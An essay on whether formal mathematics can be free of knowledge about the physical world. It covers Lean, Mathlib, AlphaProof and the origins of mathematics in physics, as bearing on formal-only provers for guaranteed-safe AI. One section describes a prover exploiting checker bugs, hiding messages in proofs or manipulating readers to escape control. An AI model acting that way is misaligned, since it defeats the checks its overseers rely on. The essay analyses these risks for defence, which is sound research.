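# Can formal mathematics be free of knowledge about the physical world?

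## What would it mean for mathematics to be free of knowledge about the world?

Formal mathematics is mathematics written in an artificial language whose rules are so exact that a computer program can check every step of a proof. Mathematicians use it to confirm that a theorem holds, and engineers use it to show that a program or chip does what its designers intended. In recent years, researchers have also used it to train AI systems. Some proposals for safe AI would have a very capable system work only on formal proofs, partly in the hope that such narrow training would leave it with no knowledge of physics, people or itself.

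People developed much of mathematics to describe things such as moving bodies, games of chance, computing machines, and the choices of buyers and sellers. A system that has learned all of mathematics has learned many such descriptions. Whether it has also learned anything about the world depends on what counts as knowledge of the world.

### Axioms, proofs and the program that checks them

An axiom is a statement that a theory assumes without proof. A formal system consists of axioms, a grammar that determines what counts as a formula, and inference rules that determine how new formulas may follow from old ones. A formal proof is a derivation that uses only those rules. Yang, Poesia and colleagues (2024) note in *Formal Mathematical Reasoning* that almost all of mathematics fits into one such system, first-order logic with the standard axioms of set theory. Textbook proofs are informal by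 comparison, since they mix symbols with ordinary prose that conveys much of the meaning.

Lean is a programming language for writing formal definitions, statements and proofs. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, describes it as the most popular such language among mathematicians. The example below, based on one from Yang and colleagues, defines the counting numbers from scratch and proves that 0 + n = n.

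```
inductive N where
  | zero : N
  | succ (k : N) : N

def add (m n : N) : N :=
  match n with
  | N.zero => m
  | N.succ k => N.succ (add m k)

theorem zero_add (n : N) : add N.zero n = n := by
  induction n with
  | zero => rfl
  | succ k ih => rw [add, ih]
```

The opening lines define a number as either zero or the successor of another number, so two is the successor of the successor of zero. Two rules then define addition: m + 0 is m, and m plus the successor of k is the successor of m + k. The first rule gives n + 0 = n immediately, but 0 + n = n needs a proof by induction, which has two cases. When n is 0, both sides compute to zero, and `rfl` (short for reflexivity) closes the case. When n is the successor of k, we can assume that 0 + k = k, which is named `ih`. By the definition of addition, the left side is the successor of 0 + k, which by `ih` equals the successor of k, the right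 side.

Commands such as `induction` and `rw` are tactics, small programs that replace a goal with simpler ones. As they run, they assemble a proof term, a complete record of the argument from the axioms to the conclusion. A separate proof checker, which Lean calls the kernel, then checks the term and does nothing else. Lean treats a statement as a type and a proof as an expression of that type, so the kernel checks a proof much as a compiler checks that a program does not add a number to a word. According to the Lean reference manual, a bug in a tactic therefore does not endanger the whole system, because the kernel still checks whatever the tactic produces.

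Acceptance by the kernel means only that the statement follows from the definitions, earlier theorems and axioms in the file and its imports. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* lists three standard axioms. One makes logically equivalent statements equal, one concerns constructing new types by treating related objects as the same, and one is a form of the axiom of choice. Lean can list the axioms that a given theorem relies on.

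Checking a proof does not establish that the statement means what was intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, gives an example. It defines a statement under the name of Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ is different from cⁿ. The definition compiles, but Lean counts 0 as a natural number, so the statement is trivially false, with a = b = c = 0 and n = 3 as a counterexample. The kernel would reject any proof of it. If the mistake had instead made the statement trivially true, a proof would have passed, and only a careful human reader would have noticed that it proved the wrong thing.

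A formal library collects definitions and theorems that have passed the checker, so that later proofs can cite them. Lean's main library is Mathlib. In 2024, Yang and colleagues counted 82,847 definitions and 161,483 theorems in it. Taylor puts it at over two million lines in November 2026, covering most of undergraduate mathematics and a substantial part of graduate study. Far larger collections now exist. Axiom's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean* announces a library of some 16 million lines for algebraic geometry alone.

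### How a prover learns

Here, a prover is an AI system that searches for formal proofs. An early example is Newell and Simon's Logic Theorist, which proved 38 theorems from *Principia Mathematica*. Yang and colleagues call it the first AI program in history.

Searching for a proof is hard because the number of candidates grows exponentially with length. With an alphabet of two symbols, there are 2ⁿ strings of length n. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) points out that breaking a proof into parts helps a great deal. There are about a trillion candidate strings for one proof of length 40, but only about two million in total for two proofs of length 20. Good intermediate statements therefore make the search much shorter, and a library is a collection of them. A neural network also narrows the search, by predicting which tactics are likely to help.

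*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta et al., 2025) describes how Google DeepMind trained one such prover, AlphaProof. Its network of 3 billion parameters first learned to predict the next token (a word or fragment of a word) in about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text. It then learned to imitate human experts from some 300,000 examples in Mathlib, each pairing the state of an unfinished proof with the tactic a person chose next. In the longest phase, AlphaProof learned by trial and error, trying to prove or disprove some 80 million formal problems that a language model had translated from about a million problems in ordinary mathematical prose.

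In that phase the reward came from Lean, so nobody had to grade anything. Each tactic subtracted one point until Lean verified a finished proof or time ran out, so a proof in four steps scored −4 and a proof in ten steps −10. Where a proof branched into several goals, the longest branch set the score. Mistranslated problems did no harm, since a formal problem that doesn't match its original can still be proved or refuted. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the five problems outside geometry, a result that has since been far surpassed. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, call AI "remarkably good at proving theorems", both formally and informally. They were writing a week after OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of which, by Xena's count, came with some Lean code.

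AlphaProof was first trained on three hundred billion tokens of code and mathematical prose, which almost certainly mention trains, dice, prices and people's names. A formal-only prover would skip that phase and use no other text that people wrote for each other. It would learn only from a formal library, a supply of formal statements and the verdicts of a checker. This is the kind of system to consider when asking whether a theorem prover could lack knowledge of the world, though some published proposals are less strict.

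### A trustworthy proof from an untrustworthy author

AI safety researchers are interested in provers mostly because of a family of designs that *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) calls guaranteed-safe AI. Each design has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect its surroundings. A safety specification states, in the model's terms, which effects are acceptable. A verifier supplies a proof that the system meets the specification, or at least a sound bound on the probability of failure. For a self-driving car, the model would cover the vehicle, the other road users and the weather, and the specification might be a rulebook for lawful driving. The guarantee depends on the model's accuracy. If the model goes wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a property proved for n steps holds in reality with probability at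 least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For an ε of one in a million, this bound is about 99% after ten thousand steps.

For systems of any complexity, the job of finding these proofs will probably fall to an AI, which need not be trustworthy. Tegmark and Omohundro argue that a proof's validity doesn't depend on the aims of the system that wrote it, and that checking a proof takes little computation even when finding it is almost impossibly hard. They cite a checker for the Metamath language that is 300 lines of Python and runs in time proportional to the length of the proof. Lean's checkers are bigger but fast enough. De Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, reports that one of them checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds. So under Tegmark and Omohundro's rule, the AI may write the program and the proof, but never the checker.

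Checkers can also have faults. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) records a kernel bug that let a malicious program get a proof of a contradiction accepted, and any theorem follows from a contradiction. Lean's developers fixed the bug and have since added more independent kernels. One of these comes with a machine-checked proof that everything it accepts has a model in set theory, provided the set theory is consistent. The risk is now smaller and lies in a few small programs that people can inspect, which is far better than having to trust the prover.

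Guaranteed-safe AI does not require the prover to be ignorant of the world. Dalrymple and colleagues say explicitly that their approach is neutral on how developers produce the AI and how they confine it. Someone might still want an ignorant prover because a valid proof establishes only that the theorem is true, not that everything else the prover does is safe. In Lean, a proof arrives as a program, and the manual warns that such code can perform arbitrary actions when it runs. It classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs as potentially malicious. A valid proof might also carry a hidden message or contain something that manipulates its reader. Dalrymple (2023), in *A list of core AI safety problems*, worries about a superintelligent system that figures out its situation and escapes through hidden messages and deception tailored to particular people.

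Tricks of that sort require some understanding of computers and people. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore consider an agent that interacts only with a theorem prover and can only add to a library of formal facts. They argue that it would have no significant knowledge of the outside world and that this would limit its potential for seeking power. Their agent does read mathematics and computer science in natural language, so it is not a formal-only prover. Ignorance of the world would not prevent every failure. Training rewards whatever the checker accepts, so a prover could find a bug in the kernel by trial and error and learn to exploit it without any notion of what a computer is. Ignorance would still be appealing as a second line of defence, if it is achievable.

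### Orbits without planets

Suppose that a formal-only prover has mastered differential equations. Among the equations within its reach is the one that governs a body under an inverse-square pull towards a fixed centre:

r″ = −μ r / |r|³

Here r is the position of the body relative to the centre, r″ is its acceleration and μ is a positive number that sets the strength of the pull. From the equation alone, the prover can derive Kepler's laws of planetary motion as theorems. It can first show that r × r′ never changes, where r′ is the velocity. Its derivative is r′ × r′ + r × r″. The first term is zero because any vector crossed with itself gives zero, and the second is zero because r″ points along r. With more work, the prover can show that a body which neither escapes nor falls straight in travels along an ellipse with the centre at one focus, and that the square of its period is proportional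 to the cube of a, half the ellipse's long axis.

In one sense, the prover has something astronomers need. It has a modelling concept, a mathematical structure that can describe some possible world, whether or not it describes ours. It has many others, and can equally well study r″ = −k r, a law under which the pull grows with distance. Bounded orbits under this law are also ellipses, but the pull comes from the centre of the ellipse, and every orbit takes the same time, 2π/√k, whatever its size. Neither set of theorems shows which of the two laws planets obey.

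World facts are truths that could have been otherwise. Examples are that planets exist, that the inverse-square law comes close to describing them, that μ has a particular value for the Sun, that the electron has a particular mass, and that human beings exist. World facts include much more than the laws of physics. Dalrymple and colleagues remark that even a perfect model of physical dynamics would not settle whether a given molecule is toxic to humans, because that depends on what human cells happen to be like, which the laws do not determine. A prover given the equation our universe obeys would still have no information about the Sun, the Earth or anybody living there.

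Suppose someone then shows the prover a few astronomical records. Jupiter is about 5.2 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is, and it takes about 11.9 years to complete an orbit. The inverse-square law predicts a period of 5.2 to the power 3/2, or about 11.9 years, while the rival law predicts one year. A system that already had both laws could in principle choose between them using a single planet, whereas one that had to invent the laws first would need far more data and time. It is much less certain that a real neural network would manage this. It might be able to use what it had learned about orbits only when choosing Lean tactics, and not when interpreting a table of telescope readings.

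Training on proofs may also leave a network with general habits of computation, such as carrying a value through a long expression or finding the earlier line that the current one depends on. These habits are learning biases, which make later learning faster or slower. A network could acquire useful ones without seeing any theorem about motion. Some could also be unhelpful, since a network trained on exact identities may handle measurements that never quite agree badly.

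The same prover might therefore be able to describe orbits, contain no information that planets exist, and still learn astronomy quickly once given the data. Whether formal mathematics is free of knowledge about the world has a different answer in each of these three respects, and each needs different evidence. Logic and information theory can show what axioms imply about the actual world. The question about modelling concepts requires examining what mathematics contains and where it came from. For learning biases, the only way to find out is to train networks and measure how they learn afterwards.

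## How much of formal mathematics was built to describe the world?

"Geometry" is Greek for measuring land. Herodotus, writing in the fifth century BC, traced the subject to Egypt, where the king taxed each plot by its size and sent surveyors to remeasure any plot that lost land to the Nile. By about 300 BC, Euclid had arranged geometry as a chain of theorems that follow from a few postulates. John von Neumann (1947), in *The Mathematician*, doubted that this arrangement separated geometry from experience, since Newton later set out his mechanics in much the same form.

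Calculus also began with practical problems. In 1615 Johannes Kepler published a way to find the volume of wine barrels by dividing a curved body into many thin slices. According to von Neumann, Newton then developed calculus and mechanics more or less together. A derivative is a rate of change, and the r″ in the equation for orbits is the second derivative of position. Gottfried Leibniz, who found calculus independently, cared more about a general method. In *How Applied Mathematics Became Pure*, the philosopher Penelope Maddy (2008) recounts how Leonhard Euler and others used that method in the 1700s to restate mechanics as a set of differential equations.

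Joseph Fourier wanted to know how heat spreads through a solid. For a thin bar, his equation is

∂u/∂t = k ∂²u/∂x²

where u is the temperature at position x and time t, and k measures how readily heat spreads in the material. Suppose the bar has length π and ice keeps both ends at zero. Then e^(−kn²t) sin nx is a solution for every whole number n. Fourier proposed that any starting temperature is a sum of such sine waves, so one can let each wave fade at its own rate and add up the results. The second wave fades four times as fast as the first, and the third nine times as fast. He published the theory in 1822, in a book that calls the study of nature "the most fertile source of mathematical discoveries".

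Nobody at the time knew exactly which functions could be written as sums of this kind. Attempts to find out produced much of modern analysis, including Bernhard Riemann's 1854 definition of the integral. They also led Georg Cantor to study infinite sets of points around 1870. Set theory, which now supplies the standard axioms for almost all of mathematics, therefore grew partly out of a question about heat.

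Probability came from gambling. In 1654 the Chevalier de Méré, a French gambler, brought Blaise Pascal an old puzzle about an unfinished game. Two players have each staked 32 coins on being the first to win three rounds, and they stop when one leads by two to one. Pascal reasoned that if they played another round, the leader would either win all 64 coins or lose the round and be entitled to 32, because the score would be level. The outcomes are equally likely, so he should get the average, 48. In 1933 Andrei Kolmogorov reduced the subject to a set, a family of its subsets, and a rule that gives each of these subsets a size, with the full set having size 1. His axioms can be used without knowing anything about dice.

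Hilbert space has a more mixed history. Around 1906 David Hilbert was studying integral equations, which arise in problems about vibration, and he treated an infinite list of numbers as a point in a space with infinitely many dimensions. Lengths and angles still make sense there if the squares of the numbers have a finite sum. He called the characteristic values of an operator on this space its spectrum. Twenty years later, physicists needed such a space for quantum mechanics, where a vector represents the state of an atom and operators represent the quantities that can be measured. The characteristic values of the energy operator are the atom's possible energies, and the differences between them give the frequencies of light that the atom emits. Physicists had long called these frequencies the atom's spectrum. Von Neumann gave the general definition of Hilbert space in the late 1920s to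 make quantum mechanics mathematically rigorous.

### Theories that found a use later

Complex numbers came out of algebra. A formula that Gerolamo Cardano published in 1545 solves x³ = 15x + 4 as

x = ∛(2 + √−121) + ∛(2 − √−121)

The equation has the ordinary solution 4, but the formula contains the square root of a negative number. In 1572 Rafael Bombelli showed how to get 4 from the formula by calculating with √−1 as if it were a number. The formula's two cube roots are 2 + √−1 and 2 − √−1, which add up to 4. In 1926 Erwin Schrödinger used √−1 in his equation for the behaviour of electrons.

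Physicists began using groups about a century after mathematicians did. A group is a collection of transformations that contains the reverse of each of its members and the result of doing any two in succession. For example, the eight ways of turning or flipping a square so that it lands on itself form a group. Évariste Galois used groups around 1830 to work out which polynomial equations can be solved in terms of roots. Maddy notes that Arthur Cayley's abstract definition, about twenty years later, attracted no interest because there were too few examples, and that physicists started using groups only in the 1920s.

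Von Neumann thought that an empirical question lay behind the debate over Euclid's parallel postulate from start to finish, although people often cite non-Euclidean geometry as the purest case of mathematics developed without regard to the physical world. Around 1830 Nikolai Lobachevsky and János Bolyai replaced the postulate with a different one and developed the geometry that followed. Bernhard Riemann extended the idea to curved spaces of any dimension in 1854. Carl Friedrich Gauss, who had set Riemann the topic, already suspected that physical space might not be Euclidean. In 1912 Marcel Grossmann recommended Riemann's geometry to Einstein, who needed it for his theory of gravity.

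These cases show that removing calculus and keeping algebra would not keep descriptions of the world out of a prover's training data. It would remove Newton's mechanics but leave complex numbers and groups, which physicists use throughout quantum theory.

### Is mathematics part of physics?

G. H. Hardy, an English number theorist, was proud that his work had no use. In *A Mathematician's Apology* (1940) he wrote that nobody had found a warlike purpose for number theory or was likely to for many years. Clifford Cocks found one in 1973, when he used number theory to devise an encryption method at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, which kept the method secret. Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman discovered the same method in 1977, and it is now called RSA, after their initials.

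A toy version uses n = 33, the product of the primes 3 and 11. The sender encrypts the number 4 by raising it to the power 3 and keeping the remainder on division by 33. 4³ is 64, which leaves 31. The receiver decrypts 31 by raising it to the power 7 and taking the remainder on division by 33, which is 4. The exponents 3 and 7 undo each other because 3 × 7 is one more than 20, and 20 is (3 − 1)(11 − 1). An eavesdropper who knows 33 and the exponent 3 can find the 7 by factoring 33, which is easy here but extremely hard when the primes have hundreds of digits.

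Hardy's forecast was wrong, though he was right about his own motives. RSA is a different kind of application from planetary orbits, because engineers built machines to follow the arithmetic rather than finding it in nature. So a theory that describes nothing when people first study it may later describe something they make.

At the other extreme, Vladimir Arnold (1997), in *On Teaching Mathematics*, calls mathematics "the part of physics where experiments are cheap". He says that people can understand why 3 × 5 equals 5 × 3 only by counting soldiers in ranks and then in files, or by finding the area of a rectangle in two ways. He also likes Carl Jacobi's discovery that a single function governs both the swing of a pendulum and the ways of writing a whole number as a sum of four squares. The logician Harvey Friedman (2002), in *V.I. Arnold on the teaching of mathematics*, objected that the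 foundations of mathematics are hardly a part of physics. Better evidence against Arnold is his own complaint that whole generations of mathematicians grew up in total ignorance of the other sciences. He thought their mathematics ugly, but they produced it, so physics can't be necessary for doing mathematics. Lean can also check by induction that multiplication works in either order, without counting physical objects.

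Von Neumann takes a middle position. He thinks that mathematical ideas come from experience, sometimes by a long and obscure route, and that mathematicians then develop them mostly by aesthetic standards. He names set theory, topology and abstract algebra as fields that have lost most of their ties to experience. His account fits the cases above fairly well. He also warns that a field too far from its source will degenerate into a mass of details unless someone brings in new empirical ideas. This warning is harder to test, because he exempts fields whose neighbours are still closer to experience and fields led by mathematicians with very good taste, and one of these exceptions could explain away almost any counterexample.

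Maddy is more interested in what happened to applied mathematics. Euler and Fourier believed that their equations were the true laws of nature. Then, around 1910, Jean Perrin's experiments convinced most of the remaining sceptics that atoms exist, and Fourier's description of heat as a smooth flow turned out to be an approximation to the jostling of molecules. Maddy concludes that scientists choose from many available mathematical structures and claim only that the world resembles them in certain respects. If so, even the heat equation, which Fourier took directly from experiments, is only a model.

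In 1960 the physicist Eugene Wigner argued in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Mathematics in the Natural Sciences* that the fit between mathematics and physics is close to a miracle. One of his examples was Newton's law of gravitation, which Newton could check only to within about 4% but which proved accurate to less than a ten-thousandth of a per cent. Another was quantum mechanics, which needs complex numbers even though Wigner thought nothing in our experience suggests them. The second example is weaker than it looks, because multiplying by √−1 turns the plane through a right angle, which makes complex numbers suited to anything that rotates or oscillates.

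Selection explains some of the rest. Wigner grants that physicists use only a fraction of mathematical concepts, and a fair test would have to count the concepts that never found a use. Richard Hamming, a computer scientist, replied in 1980 that people also create mathematics to fit a need, as when they invented vectors because single numbers could not describe forces. The success also does not extend to every science. Arnold reports Israel Gelfand's remark that mathematics is as inconceivably ineffective in biology as it is effective in physics. An article in Astronomy (2019) argues that a universe without patterns would contain no stars, atoms or people, so anyone able to ask Wigner's question must live in a universe with mathematical laws. That would explain why some mathematics fits, but not why a law based on such rough measurements should be so exact. Hamming conceded that all his explanations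 together were not enough to explain the success of mathematics.

### A jellyfish with nothing to count

Mathematicians might also have chosen different concepts if they had been different creatures. In 1995 the geometer Michael Atiyah imagined that intelligence had arisen in a solitary jellyfish deep in the Pacific. It would feel the motion, temperature and pressure of the water but would never meet separate objects, so it would have nothing to count and might never form the idea of number.

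Work on human cognition gives some support to the idea that mathematics has roots in the physical world. Zhang, Collins and colleagues (2023), in *AI for Mathematics*, cite strong evidence that people have two core systems for number, one exact and one approximate, and mention the speculation that all our mathematics rests on them. If these systems evolved, it was presumably because our ancestors benefited from counting things around them.

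Still, I doubt that the jellyfish could avoid whole numbers for ever.

It could count its own pulses. If it studied how heat spreads between two cold boundaries, it would find Fourier's waves only for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on. Its mathematics might introduce whole numbers late, as a discovery about waves, whereas Lean's libraries define them near the beginning.

A milder version of this has already happened. In *Human Mathematics in the Age of Reasoning Machines*, Akshay Venkatesh compares his approach to a 2024 Olympiad problem with AlphaProof's. Venkatesh habitually looks at remainders after division by a prime, because school algebra still works with them. AlphaProof immediately used remainders after division by ab + 1, which is usually not prime. A number theorist can easily translate between the two arguments, so the difference lies in which concepts were convenient for each and does not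 affect what is true.

### What is in Mathlib?

*The Future of AI-assisted Physics* (Krippendorf, Sarra and Tooby-Smith, 2026) reports that Mathlib had 137,019 definitions and 289,120 theorems from 772 contributors on 24 September 2026. That is about two thirds more definitions and four fifths more theorems than Yang and colleagues counted in 2024. The table shows eight areas listed on Lean's website, each with an early problem behind it and a theorem that Mathlib contains.

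| Area | An early problem | A theorem in Mathlib |
|---|---|---|
| Geometry | measuring land | the angles of a triangle add up to two right angles |
| Analysis | motion, heat and vibrating strings | the fundamental theorem of calculus |
| Dynamics | the long-term motion of the planets | Poincaré's recurrence theorem |
| Probability | dividing the stakes in a game | the strong law of large numbers |
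| Linear algebra | solving several equations at once | the Cayley–Hamilton theorem |
| Combinatorics | counting arrangements | Hall's marriage theorem |
| Abstract algebra | solving polynomial equations | the Abel–Ruffini theorem |
| Number theory | patterns among whole numbers | quadratic reciprocity |

The first four areas grew largely out of things that people measured, watched or bet on. Most of analysis and dynamics came from physics, and so did most of geometry if surveying counts as physics. A percentage for each area would not be very informative, because the areas share so many parts. *The Network Structure of Mathlib* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2026) maps how the library's named definitions and theorems depend on each other. The most heavily used mathematical ones include the real numbers, topological spaces and categories. Real numbers came from measuring continuous quantities,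 and topological spaces generalise ideas about limits from analysis. Samuel Eilenberg and Saunders Mac Lane introduced categories in 1945 to compare constructions in pure mathematics.

Mathlib also states most results far more generally than any application needs. One example is the theorem that, under mild conditions, a differential equation has exactly one solution from a given starting point. *What's missing in Mathlib?* (Kudryashov, 2024) reports that contributors added uniqueness in January 2020 and existence in November 2021. The theorem covers the orbit of a planet, but it also covers curves in infinite-dimensional spaces, and its statement gives no sign that astronomers were among its first users.

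At least one file in Mathlib comes from quantum physics. If four quantities A₀, A₁, B₀ and B₁ each equal 1 or −1, then A₀B₀ + A₀B₁ + A₁B₀ − A₁B₁ is never more than 2, because either B₀ + B₁ or B₀ − B₁ is always zero. In 1969 John Clauser and three colleagues proposed measuring the average of this combination on pairs of particles. An average above 2 would show that the particles do not carry definite values independent of distant measurements. The file contains proofs of this limit and of a higher one, 2√2 (about 2.83), which applies when the quantities are operators of the kind used in quantum mechanics. Neither proof contains the fact about the world that experiments have repeatedly found averages above 2.

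Physicists also have their own Lean libraries. *HepLean* (2024) describes a project to put definitions, theorems and calculations from high-energy physics into Lean, using Mathlib for the underlying mathematics. The project later merged with a quantum information library to form Physlib (2024). *TheoremGraph* (2026) counts 8,205 declarations in Physlib and 351,397 in Mathlib, though the Mathlib figure combines three versions. Anyone training a formal-only prover could leave out Physlib and lose very little data.

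They would also remove less physics than they might expect. In a small example, Krippendorf and colleagues define a particle as a mass, a velocity and a proof that the mass is positive, then prove that its kinetic energy, ½mv², is never negative. Without the names, a particle is a pair of real numbers, the first of them positive, and the theorem says that ½ab² ≥ 0 whenever a > 0. Mathlib already has everything needed to state and prove that. The physics library adds the information that people call the first number a mass.

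Even so, skill at mathematics does not guarantee skill at physics problems. *Lean4Physics* (Li et al., 2026) tested AI systems on college physics written in Lean. Most provers specialised in mathematics did no better than general models, although they had done better on mathematics. Li et al. suspect that these provers were overfitted to mathematical problems. Unfamiliar definitions may be part of the reason, since scores rose by an average of 11.9% when the models had access to the relevant physics library.

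### Equations for fluids

Some of the most prominent formal proofs of 2026 concern equations that people wrote down to describe fluids. Euler published his equations for an ideal fluid in 1757. Claude-Louis Navier added the effect of viscosity, or internal friction, in the 1820s, and George Stokes gave the equations their standard derivation in 1845. For a fluid that does not compress, they are

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + νΔu + f,  ∇·u = 0

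Here u is the velocity at each point and time, p is the pressure divided by the density, ν is the viscosity and f is any outside force per unit of mass. The first equation is Newton's second law for a small parcel of fluid. The left side is the parcel's acceleration as it moves, and the right side adds up the push from differences in pressure, the drag from neighbouring fluid and the outside force. The second equation means that as much fluid flows into any region as flows out. Setting ν to zero gives Euler's equations.

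For a long time nobody knew whether a smooth flow in three dimensions always stays smooth. Viscosity tends to even out differences in speed, while the term (u·∇)u, by which the flow carries itself along, can sharpen them. If the sharpening outpaces the smoothing, speeds can grow without limit in a finite time, which mathematicians call blowup. Krippendorf and colleagues report that OpenAI released a proof of blowup for the Navier-Stokes equations with an outside force, together with a Lean formalization. In November 2026, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge proved blowup with no outside force, as Terence Tao described that month in "Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity...". With Matei Coiculescu, they did the same for Euler's equations. Both proofs have versions that a computer can check.

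Real water never reaches infinite speed. It would begin to compress long before that, and the second equation would no longer hold. The equations also treat a fluid as continuous, with a definite velocity at every point. Maddy explains that this works only if there is a scale at which a small volume contains many molecules but conditions within it are nearly uniform. As a flow approaches blowup, its features shrink until no such scale is left. The theorems are therefore about the equations, and they identify a point at which the equations must stop describing any real liquid.

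Theorems about fluids can be stated using only functions of position and time, their derivatives and a few inequalities. A prover could therefore learn them, like the theorems about orbits, without any sign that fluids exist.

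## Is any part of mathematics unable to describe a physical process?

A formal library could still describe physical processes without calculus, probability, geometry and everything else that uses real numbers. The arithmetic of whole numbers would remain, and it can describe a planet's orbit to any number of decimal places, because statements about whole numbers can encode the run of any computer program, including programs that simulate planets.

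### Sand and fractions

John Conway's programming language FRACTRAN shows how the encoding works. A program is a list of fractions, and the machine's state is a single whole number. At each step the machine multiplies its state by the first fraction on the list that gives a whole number, and it stops when none does. A program that consists of the single fraction 3/2, started at 24, runs like this:

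24 → 36 → 54 → 81

It stops there because 81 × 3/2 is not a whole number. As products of primes, the four states are 2³ × 3, 2² × 3², 2 × 3³ and 3⁴. The exponent of 2 falls from 3 to 0 while the exponent of 3 rises from 1 to 4. If the exponent of 2 is the number of grains in the top of an hourglass and the exponent of 3 is the number in the bottom, the program describes three grains falling one at a time into the bottom, which already holds one.

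Larger programs need more primes. Larchey-Wendling and Forster (2020), in *Hilbert's Tenth Problem in Coq (Extended Version)*, start from a simple computer designed by Marvin Minsky, which has counters and a numbered list of instructions. Each instruction either adds 1 to a counter or subtracts 1, with a jump elsewhere in the list if the counter is at zero. Such a machine can carry out any computation if its counters have no upper limit. The translation into fractions gives each counter and each instruction its own prime. For example, instructions 1 and 2 might have the primes 5 and 7, and a counter the prime 2. When the machine is at instruction 1 and the counter holds 3, the state is 5 × 2³, or 40. "Add 1 to the counter and go to instruction 2" becomes the fraction (7 × 2)/5. Multiplying 40 by this fraction gives 112, or 7 × 2⁴.

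A single number can also encode a whole run. With two digits for each state, the hourglass run becomes 24365481. The hourglass empties if there is a number whose first pair of digits is 24, whose last pair is odd, and in which every pair x and the next pair y satisfy 2y = 3x. Longer runs need more digits per state, and picking out one state then involves powers with variable exponents. In 1931 Kurt Gödel avoided these powers by using remainders, so that addition, multiplication and ordinary logic are enough. He needed this method to encode formal proofs, which are also finite strings of symbols.

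### One equation for every program

A set of whole numbers is listable if some program could print all its members, in any order and perhaps without ever finishing. According to the Matiyasevich–Robinson–Davis–Putnam theorem, every listable set comes from a polynomial equation. More exactly, there is a polynomial P with integer coefficients such that a number a belongs to the set exactly when

P(a, z₁, …, zₙ) = 0

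has a solution in integers z₁ to zₙ. For the perfect squares, P is simply a − z². The converse is easy, because a program can try every combination of values and print a whenever it finds a solution.

The theorem took about two decades to prove. Julia Robinson showed in 1952 that polynomial equations could express powers if someone could find a polynomial equation linking two numbers, one of which grows exponentially with the other. By 1961 Martin Davis, Hilary Putnam and Robinson had proved the theorem for equations that allow variables in the exponents. In *Diophantine representation of enumerable predicates*, Matiyasevich (1971) completed the proof by providing the kind of equation Robinson had described, using every second Fibonacci number (1, 3, 8, 21, 55 and so on), each of which is about 2.6 times the one before. Combining several equations into one is much easier, since p = 0 and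 q = 0 hold together exactly when p² + q² = 0.

Larchey-Wendling and Forster checked a complete proof in Coq, a system similar to Lean. Carneiro did the hardest step, the one about powers, in *A Lean formalization of Matiyasevič's Theorem* (2018), and that proof is in Mathlib.

Suppose a program simulates the weather from a starting state numbered a. The numbers of the starting states that eventually lead to a hurricane form a listable set, because another program can run all the simulations side by side, a few steps of each at a time, and print a state's number when its simulation produces a hurricane. So there is an equation about only integers that has a solution exactly when starting state a leads to a hurricane.

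A single polynomial even works for all programs if *a* includes the program's number. *A Formal Proof of Complexity Bounds on Diophantine Equations* (Bayer and David, 2025) cites a version of degree 4 with 58 unknowns, which range over the whole numbers from 0 upwards. It also proves that 11 unknowns are enough if they may be negative, though the degree rises to about 10⁶³. No algorithm can tell which equations of these sizes have solutions, because such an algorithm could also tell which programs eventually halt, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that.

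The equation is about hurricanes only under a code that people chose, but that code is just a rule for writing a state of the atmosphere as a number. The programmer fixes it before anyone knows how the simulation will turn out, and everything after that is arithmetic. The code therefore isn't tailored to the result, as a devious code could be to make any equation about hurricanes. Still, as with the theorems about fluids, a reader can't tell from the equation alone what it describes. Hardly any of the equations that number theorists study for their own sake come from encoding a simulation.

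### Two steps of Rule 110

A process that lasts a fixed time does not even need numbers. Propositional logic has only statements that are true or false, joined by "and", "or" and "not", and it can describe a cellular automaton for as many steps as one likes. A cellular automaton of the simplest sort is a row of cells, each 0 or 1, which all change at once according to a fixed rule. In Rule 110 the next state of a cell is

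(q or r) and not (p and q and r)

where q is the cell's present state, p is its left neighbour and r is its right neighbour. In other words, as Cook (2009), in *A Concrete View of Rule 110 Computation*, explains, a 0 becomes 1 if there is a 1 on its right, and a 1 becomes 0 if it has a 1 on both sides. Anyone could build such a row out of lamps and switches.

Let a, b, c, d and e be five neighbouring cells. They determine the three inner cells after one step, u, v and w, which in turn determine the middle cell after two steps, z. The clauses below describe both steps in full. Each clause is a list of alternatives, at least one of which must be true, with ∨ for "or" and ¬ for "not".

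```
First step
u:  (¬u ∨ b ∨ c)  (¬u ∨ ¬a ∨ ¬b ∨ ¬c)  (u ∨ b ∨ ¬c)  (u ∨ ¬b ∨ c)  (u ∨ a ∨ ¬b)
v:  (¬v ∨ c ∨ d)  (¬v ∨ ¬b ∨ ¬c ∨ ¬d)  (v ∨ c ∨ ¬d)  (v ∨ ¬c ∨ d)  (v ∨ b ∨ ¬c)
w:  (¬w ∨ d ∨ e)  (¬w ∨ ¬c ∨ ¬d ∨ ¬e)  (w ∨ d ∨ ¬e)  (w ∨ ¬d ∨ e)  (w ∨ c ∨ ¬d)

Second step
z:  (¬z ∨ v ∨ w)  (¬z ∨ ¬u ∨ ¬v ∨ ¬w)  (z ∨ v ∨ ¬w)  (z ∨ ¬v ∨ w)  (z ∨ u ∨ ¬v)
```

Suppose that only e is 1 at the start. The clause (w ∨ d ∨ ¬e) then forces w to be 1, since d is 0 and e is 1. The clause (¬v ∨ c ∨ d) forces v to be 0, since c and d are both 0. With v at 0 and w at 1, the clause (z ∨ v ∨ ¬w) forces z to be 1. These clauses therefore imply that if only the lamp two places to the right is lit at the start, the middle lamp will be lit two steps later.

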